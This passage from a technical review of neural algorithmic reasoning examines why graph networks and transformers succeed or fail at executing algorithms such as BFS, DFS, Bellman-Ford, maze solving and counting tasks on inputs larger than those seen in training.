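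The networks scored about 99% on DFS at the sizes used in training, so what they had learned worked only on small graphs. The higher averages without traces fit the other evidence on hints, but part of the difference may come from the settings, because some of the BFS and Bellman-Ford runs with traces used slightly different ones, such as added regularization. For Bellman-Ford, the best run with traces was also marginally better than the best without.

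Saldyt and Kambhampati then measured faithfulness by how accurately a network predicted the algorithm's intermediate states and how closely its attention matched the algorithm's selections. Neither measure was strongly related to accuracy on larger graphs. The networks predicted BFS and Bellman-Ford traces well only in the early steps. Their attention barely resembled the compiled version's at the start of a run and resembled it even less later.

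### Are parallel algorithms easier to learn?

BFS and DFS need similar information about a graph but use it in a different order. BFS can process every node at the edge of the search at once, while each move of DFS depends on where the search has already been. Saldyt and Kambhampati propose that gradient descent works best for algorithms in the class NC, which a polynomial number of processors can run in parallel in time that grows as a power of the logarithm of the input size. DFS that visits neighbours in a fixed order is a standard example of a problem that computer scientists consider inherently sequential.

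They tested two simpler explanations. DFS has longer traces, so they rewrote the BFS traces to add one neighbour at a time. The average BFS score was still 92.9%. DFS traces also contain more kinds of information, so they removed everything except the predecessors and the visited marks. The average DFS score was 11.7%, almost the same as before.

Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023), in *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution*, had earlier compared parallel and sequential algorithms for the same task. They trained networks on three such pairs and tested them on inputs of size 64. For sorting, they compared bubble sort with a method that swaps many neighbouring pairs at once. On [5, 2, 4, 3, 1], the parallel method swaps 5 with 2 and 4 with 3 in the first round, and the list is in order after five rounds. Another pair of algorithms finds strongly connected components, the groups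 of nodes in a directed graph that can all reach one another. The sequential algorithm uses DFS, and the more parallel one uses repeated BFS.

| Task | Attention network: sequential | Attention network: parallel | Message-passing network: sequential | Message-passing network: parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a list | 3.4% | 100% | 79.8% | 100% |
| Sorting | 28.6% | 34.3% | 34.5% | 52.4% |
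| Strongly connected components | 28.9% | 76.6% | 34.0% | 75.0% |

With 128 numbers per node, as in the table, the parallel version did better in every comparison, including with two other architectures. With 8, the message-passing network did better on sequential sorting (40.8%) than on parallel sorting (30.6%). The sorting results varied so much between the three runs that the advantage there is uncertain. Engelmayer and colleagues expected parallel algorithms to help because they leave fewer nodes idle, but this explains the results only loosely. In the worst case, the two algorithms for strongly connected components waste similar shares of the network's work, yet the parallel one improved on its sequential version far more than parallel sorting did. The researchers conclude that idle nodes can harm accuracy, but keeping every node busy doesn't guarantee success.

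### Other reasons why DFS might fail

The standard test graphs make BFS look easier than it is. According to Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, the 64-node graphs in CLRS-30 connect each pair of nodes with probability 0.5, so the chance that a given node is more than two hops from the start is about one in a hundred million. BFS therefore takes about two rounds, while DFS has to visit 64 nodes one after another. Even when the BFS traces are rewritten as a longer sequence, the network can still find the answer in two rounds without following the trace. This control therefore rules out long traces as the cause of the difference between BFS and DFS, but not long computations.

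On a chain of 64 nodes, by contrast, BFS starting from one end would need 63 rounds and would be as sequential as DFS. The number of steps that must happen in order depends on the graph as well as the algorithm.

Scoring could also understate performance on DFS. A graph usually has many valid depth-first trees, as *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) notes, but CLRS-30 accepts only the one that follows the node order. In the five-node example, the accepted search goes from A to B to C to D to E. A search that goes from A to C to B to D to E is also a correct DFS, but only two of its five pointers match, so it would score 40%. However, the trained networks scored 99% on small graphs, so they had learned the required order there, and it seems unlikely that they switched to a different valid order on larger graphs.

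DFS remains hard to learn even when several answers are accepted. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions* (2024) trained networks to predict a distribution over valid pointers, and accuracy was low even on small graphs. Part of the difficulty is combining the solutions. If half of the valid trees point B to A and C to B, and the other half point B to C and C to A, choosing each pointer separately can make B and C point to each other.

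Some networks do learn DFS, which is the strongest evidence against a general barrier to learning sequential algorithms. Hint-ReLIC, the method based on inputs that share a next step, scored 100% on 64-node graphs, while an earlier network trained on ordinary hints scored 47.8%. Hint-ReLIC also uses reversed pointers as extra hints, and *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions* describes DFS as hard without such changes. Networks with a stack had also reached 100%, on 96-node graphs.

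Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tested much larger graphs. Their discrete-state networks, trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes, got every DFS pointer right on test graphs of up to 1,600 nodes in all five runs. At 1,600 nodes, an ordinary baseline got 23.1% of the pointers right and solved no graph completely. Without the discrete states, their design did no better than the baselines on any task.

This disproves the strong claim that gradient descent can't learn a sequential algorithm. But these networks were trained with teacher forcing, so every training step began from the correct state. They only had to learn single moves of depth-first search, such as going on to an unvisited neighbour or going back when there is none. A single move isn't especially sequential. The hard part is making a long series of moves without an error that spoils the rest, and discrete states largely remove that problem.

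Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tried training without hints only on BFS, and no network reached a perfect validation score. The best networks used their $k$ states to number the layers around the starting node, and their updates stopped resembling BFS beyond distance $k$. So even a parallel algorithm was hard to learn in this design when the network had to find the steps itself. The parallel hypothesis is most plausible for this kind of learning, where a network has to discover a whole computation and shallow computations are easier to find.

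### Training a compiled network further

Saldyt and Kambhampati found that ordinary training often damaged a perfect set of compiled weights. In two sets of runs that started from compiled weights, accuracy after training averaged about 81% and 82%, with standard deviations of about 15 percentage points. The results depended heavily on the order of the training examples, and the best runs ended at 97.7% and 100%.

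Saldyt and Kambhampati attribute the damage to the noise of training on small batches and to the scalar bottleneck. With 64 nodes, neighbouring identities are only 1/64 apart, so an error of 0.008 in the predecessor number is enough to select the wrong node. Their plots of the training loss also show that the learned solutions lie in flatter regions than the compiled ones, where small changes to the weights do less harm. This may partly explain why training rarely finds anything like the compiled weights.

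One remedy is to limit how far the weights can move. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, start with a network that exactly computes known statistics of an image's texture, and then fine-tune it to classify real images. They keep the new weights $\Theta$ close to the original ones:

$$\|\Theta - \Theta_0\|_2 \le R.$$

Under a stability condition, they prove a bound on the gap between training and test error that grows in proportion to $R$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples. They claim only that the fine-tuned network roughly keeps its original interpretation. Compiled Bellman-Ford depends on precise values, so even a small $R$ might allow too much change.

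### A different algorithm or a different encoding?

The compiled network is only one way to implement Bellman-Ford. A trained network could scale its distances, as the two-step networks described earlier can, or spread each one over many numbers. A mismatch between individual numbers in the two networks' hidden states is therefore only weak evidence that the trained network runs a different algorithm.

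Comparing attention avoids some of this problem, because attention shows which nodes each node gets its information from, however the network encodes that information. But two correct networks can still have different attention patterns. By the third step of the example, B already has its final distance of 3. A network can keep that value by having B attend to itself, or recompute it as 1 + 2 by having B attend to C. Such choices become more common as more distances become final, and this is also when the trained networks moved further from the compiled one. So the later mismatch is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems.

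The learned network is also likely to differ from the compiled one on Bellman-Ford, because the standard attention network doesn't include edge weights in the values it passes along and so can't add up distances the way the compiled network does. Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that it might carry the information indirectly through attention, or leave the calculation to the decoder. When they added edge weights to the messages, the average score rose from 86.6% to 90.7%, but the best run improved only from 92.2% to 92.7%.

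However, a different encoding can't explain wrong answers. None of the full-sized Bellman-Ford networks scored above 93% in these tests on larger graphs, so none executed the algorithm reliably, whether the fault was in the procedure or the arithmetic. The BFS results are harder to interpret because at least one network trained without traces scored 100%. A mismatch with the compiled BFS network wouldn't show that this network used another algorithm.

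Deciding such cases requires a comparison that allows for different encodings. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, study how to tell whether two models share an interpretation, and note that the field has no precise definition of a valid interpretation. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026), in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, use causal abstraction to test whether trained transformers implement an algorithm's formal specification. A similar test on the most accurate BFS networks could show whether they keep a "visited" bit in some other form.

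## State carried from step to step

A network can keep correct "visited" marks for the first five steps of a search and get them wrong at step fifty, even though its weights are the same throughout. Each step starts from the hidden state that the previous step produced, and over a long run that state can drift to values that never occurred in training. The hints constrain the network only on states that occur in the short runs used in training.

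Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi traced one such failure in detail in networks trained on BFS. Others have tried to prevent these failures by limiting what passes from one step to the next or by training networks to reach the answer from any state.

### Nodes marked too early

In Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi's main network, every node has a hidden state, which the network updates at each step using the average of the neighbours' states. The network's other inputs are a flag for the starting node, which nodes it has marked as reached so far, and each node's degree (its number of neighbours) divided by 8. BFS doesn't need the degree, but graph networks often receive it. The network marks a node as reached when its score for that node rises above zero, and marks are permanent.

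The 6,000 training graphs had at most 16 nodes each. About 99% were at most five hops deep, and none was deeper than eight. Only 156 of the 61,200 nodes were more than five hops from the start, so the hints rarely required a node to stay unmarked for more than five steps.

The researchers built test graphs that were both deep and dense. Each was a chain of 16-node cliques, groups in which every node is connected to every other, with two edges between consecutive cliques. The longest chains had 64 cliques and were about 77 hops deep on average. The researchers also built sparse mazes about 400 hops deep.

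They trained networks from 23 random seeds in two ways. In standard training, the gradient passes back through the hidden state, so the error at each step also adjusts the computation at earlier steps. In the other, they detached the state from the gradient after every step, so the state still passed forward but each error adjusted only the computation at its own step.

All 46 networks were perfect on the deep mazes. On the deep chains, 6 of the 23 standard networks failed, but none of the detached ones did. All six failed in the same way, which the researchers call a premature flood. After several correct steps, the network marked nodes that the search hadn't reached yet. On one graph, a network was exact until step 16 and had marked all 1,024 nodes by step 17. The six networks marked between 22% and 92% of nodes too early, and none too late. The final marks were still right, but the predecessor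 pointers were often wrong because they depend on the order in which nodes are marked.

The difference between 6 and 0 failures has a p-value of 0.031, which rises to 0.16 after correction for the study's eight main comparisons, so it is only weak evidence that detaching the state helps. The evidence for the flood is much stronger, because the researchers could turn it on and off in already trained networks.

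### Resetting the state and changing the degree

The first intervention set the hidden state to zero every four steps but kept the marks, which contain all the progress that BFS needs to remember. This repaired five of the six networks and harmed none of the others, so the floods had built up in the hidden state. The sixth network flooded within five steps, too early for the reset to help.

The same six networks were exact on chains of 64 smaller cliques, with four or eight nodes each, even though these chains were about 68 and 83 hops deep, so depth alone didn't cause the errors. The important difference was the degree input, which averaged 0.62 in training and was above 1.38 for only 1% of nodes. In a clique of 16 it is at least 1.88, a value that occurred only once in training.

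Fixing this input at 1.0 for every node made all 46 networks exact on all 21 test sets. These included shallow but dense random graphs of 800 nodes, on which the standard networks had got 58% of the pointers right and the detached ones 77%. Setting the input to 1.9 at every node of a maze caused floods where there had been none, with all six networks marking at least 90% of the nodes too early. Floods also started sooner at higher values. One network flooded after 48 steps at 1.6, after 16 at 1.9 and after 2 at 3.0.

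There are two ways this could work. The state might count steps whatever the input, with a high degree only making the network act on the count. Or a high degree might itself push the state towards "reached", a little further at every step. To distinguish counting from drift, the researchers held the degree input at a typical value for the first $k$ steps and then switched to the true value. If a network normally floods at step $t^*$, the predictions are

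$$\text{drift: } k + t^*, \qquad \text{counting: } \max(t^*,\, k+1).$$

A drifting state makes no progress towards the flood during the typical steps, so the flood comes $k$ steps late. A counting state keeps counting, so the flood comes as soon as the input switches, or at its usual step if that is later. These are the median results for $k = 32$:

| Normal flood step | Drift predicts | Counting predicts | Observed |
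|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 33 | 35 |
| 10 | 42 | 33 | 38 |
| 16 | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| 23 | 55 | 33 | 50 |
| 24.5 | 56.5 | 33 | 53 |
| 42 | 74 | 42 | 70.5 |

The researchers used a rule they had fixed in advance, and all the values of $k$ they tried, to classify three networks as drifting, three as in between and none as counting. In the in-between networks, typical inputs also moved the state towards the flood, but more slowly than high inputs did.

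An invented example shows why the training hints don't prevent this. Suppose the score of an unreached node starts at −8 and a high degree raises it by 0.5 per step. After five steps it is −5.5, and the loss is only about 0.004. After 16 steps it reaches zero, and beyond that the network wrongly marks the node as reached. No training graph needs that many steps, and hardly any training node has such a high degree, so the training loss produces almost no gradient to remove the drift.

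Detaching the state seems to make networks less sensitive to the degree without removing the weakness. In tests of three detached networks, all three flooded once the input reached somewhere between 2.2 and 2.9.

### Remedies that worked and remedies that didn't

Dropping the degree input before training removed every failure, and so did adding 200 chains of eight cliques to the 6,000 training graphs. These chains were both denser and deeper than the original graphs, but the extra depth wasn't what removed the failures. Adding 2,000 chains of four cliques, none more than seven hops deep, also stopped the floods. With 2,000 sparse grids up to 26 hops deep instead, one standard network still flooded, and accuracy on large dense graphs stayed low.

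Detaching the state did not prevent failures in other versions of the network. In one, the researchers removed the degree input and summed the neighbours' states instead of averaging them. A sum grows with the number of neighbours, so, like the degree input, it can leave its training range. The minimum in the Bellman-Ford networks described earlier doesn't grow in this way. With sums, 15 of 23 standard networks and 10 of 23 detached ones failed on the deep chains. Some flooded, while others marked nodes too late or never. Another version had the degree input but a different rule for updating the state, and all 23 networks failed under both kinds of training.

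Two methods from research on maze-solving networks are also meant to stop a network from depending on how many steps it has run. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) runs the network for a random number of steps without training it, then trains it to finish the problem from the state it has reached. With this added, 5 of 23 BFS networks still flooded. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) starts half of the training examples from random hidden states instead of zeros. With this method, 1 of 23 networks flooded, down from six. That is promising, but with so few seeds the improvement could be chance (p = 0.06).

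### Floods in the benchmark's own networks

A high degree input can't be the only cause, because Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also found floods in networks that don't receive one. They trained three designs from the SALSA-CLRS benchmark (GIN, PGN and RecGNN) with the benchmark's own code, and examined the networks that were nearly perfect on small graphs. Floods occurred in 3 of 7 GIN networks, 1 of 10 PGN networks, and none of 8 RecGNN networks.

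These floods started at a nearly fixed step, around 18, 28, 39 or 94 depending on the network, in both sparse mazes and dense chains. That looks more like counting steps, but the researchers didn't test what the state contained. They had predicted at most one flooding network per design, but three GIN networks flooded, which conflicts with their explanation of the cause.

The benchmark's test graphs would reveal few of these failures. Only its Delaunay graphs of 1,600 nodes regularly take more than 18 steps, and one GIN network flooded on 199 of the 200 examined. A good test for such failures therefore needs deep graphs, some of them dense, and a score for the timing of each mark. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also recommend checking whether any input or sum leaves its training range, though this check wouldn't have caught the floods in GIN and PGN. They studied only BFS, whose hints are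 unusually simple, so it is unknown how often networks trained on other algorithms fail in this way.

### Dropping the history

If the trouble builds up in the hidden state, one solution is not to carry that state from step to step. *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Bohde, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the hints in CLRS-30 contain the algorithm's entire state. For insertion sort, the hints give the current order, the item just inserted and the position in the list, which together determine the next step. Since earlier steps add nothing, carrying information from them in a hidden state can only give the network something irrelevant to rely on.

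Their network, ForgetNet, leaves the previous hidden state out of the encoder's input:

$$z_i^{(t)} = f_A\big(x_i^{(t)}, h_i^{(t-1)}\big) \quad\text{becomes}\quad z_i^{(t)} = f_A\big(x_i^{(t)}\big),$$

where $x_i^{(t)}$ includes the network's latest hint predictions. This improved results on 23 of the 30 tasks, but made some of the others much worse. Early in training the predicted hints are poor, and without a hidden state each step has only those poor hints to work from. The gradient also has a harder route back through many steps.

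A second version, G-ForgetNet, therefore multiplies the old hidden state by a learned gate $g_i^{(t)}$, with entries between 0 and 1:

$$z_i^{(t)} = f_A\big(x_i^{(t)},\ g_i^{(t)} \odot h_i^{(t-1)}\big).$$

The training loss includes a penalty on the size of the gate. The hidden state can help early in training, and the penalty then pushes the gate shut. In Floyd-Warshall, for instance, the amount of old state that got through fell almost to zero. These are some of the scores on inputs of 64 nodes:

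| Algorithm | Ordinary hidden state | ForgetNet | G-ForgetNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFS | 30.3% | 97.1% | 74.3% |
| Insertion sort | 70.6% | 95.2% | 98.4% |
| Naive string matching | 80.3% | 62.2% | 97.0% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 53.0% | 38.1% | 56.3% |
| Heapsort | 48.1% | 46.9% | 57.5% |
| Average of all 30 tasks | 73.2% | 79.0% | 82.9% |

G-ForgetNet beat the ordinary network on every task, but on DFS it did much worse than ForgetNet. Perhaps the gate let the network learn behaviors early in training that later training didn't remove. ForgetNet's result on DFS is striking because Bohde and colleagues trained it without teacher forcing, which other DFS networks had seemed to need. The history that earlier networks carried may have caused much of their difficulty with DFS.

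Inputs of 64 nodes usually leave little room for a late flood, but Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi tested a close relative of ForgetNet on deeper graphs. It was perfect on the deep chains and mazes in all 23 runs. On the dense 800-node graphs, it got only 69% of the pointers right, because an unfamiliar degree can still cause errors within a single step, even though dropping the history prevents them from building up in a hidden state.

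The method also depends on complete hints. If the hints for insertion sort omitted the position in the list, ForgetNet could not reliably track which item to insert next. Someone who knows the algorithm has to make sure nothing is missing.

### Rounding the state

The discrete networks of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, which made no errors on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes, carry a state from step to step but restrict it to a few values. After each step, the network scores the $k$ allowed states for every node and edge and keeps only the highest-scoring one. The choice is soft early in training, so that gradients can pass through it, and gradually becomes all-or-nothing.

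Rounding removes small errors before they can add up. If a node's scores are 0.9 for "not reached" and 0.1 for "reached", the next step starts from exactly "not reached". A node that has waited fifty steps is therefore in the same state as one that has waited two. The slow drift that caused the floods can't build up, because an error survives rounding only if it is large enough to change the choice within a single step.

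Edge weights and distances can't be rounded to a few values without losing information, so the network keeps them in a separate channel. Each node takes a message from exactly one neighbour, and these numbers affect the network's choices only by breaking ties between neighbours that are otherwise equally good. The network can increase a number by one, keep it, or push it along an edge, where it is added to the number already there. In the five-node graph, C can push its distance of 1 onto the edge to B, which has weight 2, and the edge can then push the total of 3 to B. These operations are built in and the network learns only when to use each one, so it can't learn to add slightly wrongly.

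This design also makes exact checking possible. A node's next state depends only on its current state and the one message it receives, and that message depends only on the states of the nodes and edges involved. BFS needs two node states and two edge states, so there are eight combinations of a node's state, its chosen neighbour's state and the state of the edge between them, regardless of the graph's size. A program can try all eight and compare each result with the textbook BFS step.

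The choice of neighbour needs a separate check that, for every combination of states, having the best number makes a neighbour more attractive. If every transition and every choice is correct, the first step is correct, so the second starts from a correct state, and so on for any number of steps. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked their trained networks this way. A network with 128 continuous numbers per node has far too many possible states to list, so tests can only sample them.

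Having few states also makes ordinary test results more informative. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova note that if a BFS network has only two node states and two edge states, a perfect score on a sufficiently varied validation set implies that it will work on graphs of any size, because such a set covers every transition. With more states, a network could instead number the layers of the search, as the networks trained without hints do.

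These guarantees require a lot of built-in knowledge. The designers choose the states from the hints, supply the arithmetic, and specify how many steps the network runs. They also changed the benchmark's DFS hints to fit the design, much as the discrete insertion sorter relied on hand-picked labels. Because each node takes input from one neighbour at a time, the network can't average over its neighbours in a single step, and it can't follow the hints of some CLRS-30 algorithms one step at a time. The check also applies only to a trained network, and nothing guarantees that training will produce one that passes, although the researchers found training fairly reliable.

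### Mazes

Recurrent maze solvers work without hints or a fixed list of states. Bansal and colleagues gave their network a picture of a maze and trained it to output a picture of the route. The network applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can run longer on harder mazes. Earlier recurrent networks often got worse when they ran for too long, a problem called overthinking. Their most important fix was to supply the original maze again at every iteration.

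After training on 9×9 mazes with up to 30 iterations, the network solved about 97% of 59×59 mazes and 74% of 201×201 mazes. Versions that received the maze only at the start failed on the 59×59 mazes. When the researchers gave the network one maze with the hidden state from another, it still solved the maze it was given. It also recovered after they replaced its state with zeros.

Anil and colleagues call this property path independence. Repeatedly applying $x \to x + 1$ gives a result that depends on the starting value and the number of steps. Repeatedly applying $x \to (x+1)/2$ leads to 1 from any start. They studied equilibrium networks, which look for a hidden state $z^*$ that the next step would leave unchanged:

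$$z^* = f(x, z^*).$$

On 13×13 mazes, a path-independent network was 100% accurate, even when the researchers searched for starting states that would make it fail. A path-dependent network was 87% accurate from its usual starting state and 0% accurate from starting states found this way.

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues tested the best network from each of these two projects on mazes that differed from the training mazes in other ways. Both networks had trained only on mazes that had no loops and started at a dead end.

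- Larger mazes caused few problems. With 3,000 iterations, the recurrent network solved every test maze, up to 99×99. The equilibrium network was nearly perfect up to 59×59 and then got worse.
- Starting squares with more than one exit caused errors even at the training size. On 9×9 mazes, accuracy fell from 100% to 72% for the recurrent network and to 94% for the equilibrium network. Running longer didn't help.
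- Loops reduced the accuracy of both networks sharply, and again more iterations made no difference.

The recurrent network's errors on loops suggest that it had learned to solve mazes by filling in every dead end, then every dead end this creates, until only the route is left. This method works in any maze without loops, but a loop has no dead end, so it stays in the answer. Knutson and colleagues compared the recurrent network's output with this method's on 143,000 mazes that had dead-end starts, many of them with loops. The two agreed on 98.8% of the mazes, including some that both got wrong.

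But dead-end filling also handles starting squares with several exits, and the network often failed on them. So it had learned something close to dead-end filling that worked only for the kind of start it had trained on. The comparison covers only final answers, so it doesn't show that the network fills the dead ends in the same order as the algorithm.

Adding a few mazes with loops to the training data greatly improved overall accuracy but made the networks worse at solving larger mazes. Knutson and colleagues couldn't identify any algorithm in these retrained networks. The original training data had at least allowed a simple rule that works at every size.

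### What the iterations converge to

Knutson and colleagues found that Bansal and colleagues' network usually alternates between two states. Bansal and colleagues had thought it settled into a fixed point. The network alternated on 79 of 100 mazes at 9×9, and on at least 88 of every 100 at larger sizes up to 59×59. On a few mazes it jumped back and forth between two loops of states. The equilibrium network always settled, yet it was less accurate on the largest mazes. A network can therefore answer correctly without settling, as long as the decoder reads the same answer from every state in the cycle. But a program that runs the network until the hidden state stops changing would never finish if the network cycles.

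Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, give a condition under which further steps can't change the answer. Let $z_t$ be the hidden state after step $t$, and let $\mu(z_t)$ be the distance within which every state decodes to the same answer. The answer is final if

$$\sum_{u \ge t} \|z_{u+1} - z_u\| < \mu(z_t).$$

The left side is the total distance the state still has to travel. If that distance is smaller than the margin, the state can never move far enough to change the answer. For example, if the next move has length 0.1 and each later move is half as long as the one before, the total is 0.2, and a margin of 0.3 is enough. If every move has length 0.01, the total is infinite, and the answer may hold for a long time and then suddenly change, much as in a premature flood. Researchers have to estimate the remaining distance from the moves they have measured,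 so the guarantee holds only if the moves keep shrinking.

This condition is sufficient for stable answers but not necessary. The recurrent maze solver fails it because it keeps jumping between two states, but its answers don't change.

To encourage networks to settle, Viakhirev and colleagues add the length of the final update, $\|z_T - z_{T-1}\|$, to the training loss. They tested this on problems that need more steps than those in training but are no larger, which separates the effect of longer computation from that of larger inputs. On Sudoku puzzles with more blanks than any in training, accuracy rose from 19% at the training depth to 34% with more steps. Without the extra term, accuracy never got above about 3%. On a task of finding which nodes a search can reach in 16-node graphs, removing the term didn't lower the best accuracy, but running for 128 steps then lowered accuracy by up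 to 37 percentage points. The term didn't help every architecture, and one no longer fit its training data when the term was added.

Among the 164 networks that had learned their tasks, 17 settled, and none of these lost more than 0.4 percentage points when run longer. Of those whose states kept drifting, 22% lost more than 10 points. But a network can settle on a wrong answer. Without the connections along Sudoku's rows, columns and boxes, the network settled more strongly than any other version but solved no puzzles.

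## Transformers on inputs longer than those in training

A graph network or a recurrent maze solver can run for more steps on a larger input. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a 12-layer model applies the same 12 layers to a string of ten letters and a string of ten thousand. Each layer processes all positions at once, and each position can use information from all the positions before it. A procedure that handles letters one at a time doesn't fit into a single pass, so to work at every length, a transformer has to learn a procedure whose number of stages doesn't grow with the input.

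Only some tasks have such a procedure. Researchers now have a theory that predicts fairly well which tasks a transformer can learn to do on inputs longer than those in training. It is much less informative about how long the training inputs need to be.

### Short programs for a transformer

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained transformers to count from one number to another, so that 2 and 5 should give 2, 3, 4, 5. A model trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers was nearly perfect on sequences of 100. But when the task was to say whether a string contains an even number of 1s (parity), the models did no better than chance on strings just five symbols longer than those in training.

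To explain the difference, the researchers used RASP, a programming language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to match a transformer's operations. It has no loops or branches. Zhou and colleagues defined a restricted version, RASP-L, in which each line of a program fits into at most one transformer layer. RASP-L also forbids most arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input, because a network is unlikely to learn such arithmetic in a form that works at every length.

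They conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and no shorter program fits the training data but fails on longer inputs. This is the argument from simplicity again, with a measure of simplicity designed for transformers. The conjecture held for the seven main tasks they tested. Models generalized on the four tasks that have short programs (counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol, and copying a string without repeated symbols) but not on the other three (parity, ordinary addition, and copying a string with repeated symbols). Repeats matter because a model can copy by finding the current symbol in the original string and writing the symbol after it, which works only if the current symbol occurs once.

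Whether a transformer can add numbers longer than those in training also depends on the training data. Zhou and colleagues trained models on random sums, with markers to help match up the digits of the two numbers. The models could add longer random numbers, but they failed on 50-digit sums in which a carry runs the whole way, as it does in 381 + 619. Random sums rarely carry a 1 through many digits, so each digit of the answer usually depends on only a few digits of the input. The models had evidently learned a substitute for the addition algorithm that relied on short carries. Models trained with long carries as common as short ones generalized to the hard sums as well. Writing the answer with the units first also worked, even with random training sums, because each carry then depends only on the previous step.

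### Counting and comparing

RASP-L had no complete formal definition, so nobody could prove that a task had no RASP-L program. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, used a related language with a precise definition, called C-RASP, where the C stands for counting. A C-RASP program can count the positions so far that meet a condition, add and subtract counts, compare them, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". The program's answer is the value of its last line at the end of the string.

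Majority, the task of deciding whether a string has more a's than b's, takes three lines:

$$A(i) = \#\{j \le i : \text{letter } j \text{ is } a\}$$
$$B(i) = \#\{j \le i : \text{letter } j \text{ is } b\}$$
$$M(i) = \big(A(i) > B(i)\big)$$

On the string abbaa, the program computes:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | a | b | b | a | a |
| $A$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
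| $B$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $M$ | yes | no | no | no | yes |

A one-layer transformer can determine whether a string has more a's than b's. If attention spreads evenly over all positions, and each a contributes 1 and each b contributes −1, the average is positive exactly when there are more a's. For abbaa, the average is 1/5. The size of the average depends on the string's length, but this rule holds at any length.

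No C-RASP program computes parity. The reason is easiest to see on a long string of a's, with a program that has no information about position except the order of the letters. A condition such as "this letter is a" is always true, so its count rises by one at every position. Sums and differences of such counts also change at a constant rate. When two quantities change at constant rates, one eventually stays ahead or they stay level, so any comparison between them eventually stops changing. Counting the positions where that comparison is true then gives another count that eventually changes at a constant rate, and the same reasoning applies to every later line of the program. Parity changes at every a, so the program cannot compute it.

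Giving the program the position of each letter helps only a little. It could then handle a string of only a's by checking whether the last position is even, but if the string also contains b's, the last position no longer equals the number of a's. Huang and colleagues proved that no such program can compute parity, even if its conditions can depend on repeating patterns of positions and on nearby letters. They proved the same for deciding whether the last letter other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's is a b. This task needs only one bit of memory, but a count of how often something has happened doesn't show what happened most recently.

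They then connected programs to learning. For each maximum input length $n$, their idealized learner considers only transformers that give the right answer on every input up to length $n/2$, and picks one whose complexity is within $1/n$ of the lowest among them.

The complexity measure increases with the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and the use of attention that depends on distance. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then beyond some value of $n$ every chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length $n$, even though it was fitted only to inputs up to length $n/2$. The proof relies on the complexity staying bounded, which leaves only finitely many different algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some length, so once $n/2$ exceeds all those lengths, only correct algorithms fit the training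 inputs.

Ordinary training has no such guarantee, because it doesn't cover every short input or search for the least complex network that fits. C-RASP's predictions therefore have to be tested in practice. Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of length up to 50 and tested them on lengths from 101 to 150. Their tasks included 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize by reading one letter at a time. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of these languages and proved that the other four have none. The models generalized on the 13 and failed on the other four. Huang and colleagues chose each model's settings partly by its accuracy on lengths up to 100, so the successes show that a transformer can generalize on these tasks, not that any given training run will.

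### A test for regular languages

Until recently, someone had to find a C-RASP program for each new language or prove that none existed. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, August 2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether a regular language has such a program. The algorithm tries to break the language's machine down into a series of integer counters, each of which can read the ones before it, by removing one counter at a time. The language has a C-RASP program if nothing is left at the end, and has none if the algorithm gets stuck. The running time is polynomial in the number of different effects a string can have on the machine's states, a number that can be far larger than the number of states.

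Two of their examples look almost the same. One language consists of any sequence of the blocks ab and bbaa, and the other of any sequence of ab and aabb. Transformers generalized very differently on the two. The lead, meaning the number of a's so far minus the number of b's, helps explain why.

- With ab and bbaa, a lead that falls below zero must reach −2 exactly once before it returns to zero. A program can count how often the lead has dropped from 0 to −1 and how often it has reached −2. If the two counts differ at any point where the lead is zero, the string is illegal.
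- With ab and aabb, the lead may reach 2 once in a block or not at all. Totals over the whole string therefore don't reveal whether the current block has already been there, and there is no program.

The second result depends on the model receiving no position information, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments. A program that can also read the previous letter can handle ab and aabb, because an a that brings the lead to 2 is legal only directly after another a. Most practical models receive position information, so the August test underestimates them on some languages.

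The researchers checked its predictions on 125 languages. They trained small GPT-2 models to output the machine's state after each letter, using strings of up to 50 letters, and tested them on strings of up to 500. The models stayed nearly perfect well beyond length 50 on languages with a program, but their accuracy soon collapsed on languages without one.

These are best-case results. For each language, the researchers chose the model settings with the highest accuracy on the longest test strings, then tried up to 1,000 random starting points until five runs were perfect on short strings, and plotted the best of the five. This selection makes the failures more convincing, since even the best of many attempts failed, but it makes the successes weaker evidence of what a developer would get by training one model once.

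C-RASP also doesn't identify the procedure that a successful model uses, because many programs can recognize any language that one can. Zhou and colleagues had already described their conjecture as phenomenological rather than mechanistic. For example, tracking shuffles includes tracking parity, so C-RASP correctly predicts that the shuffle-tracking models described earlier fail on long series, but it doesn't predict that one of their two mechanisms keeps working on longer series than the other.

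### How long the training strings must be

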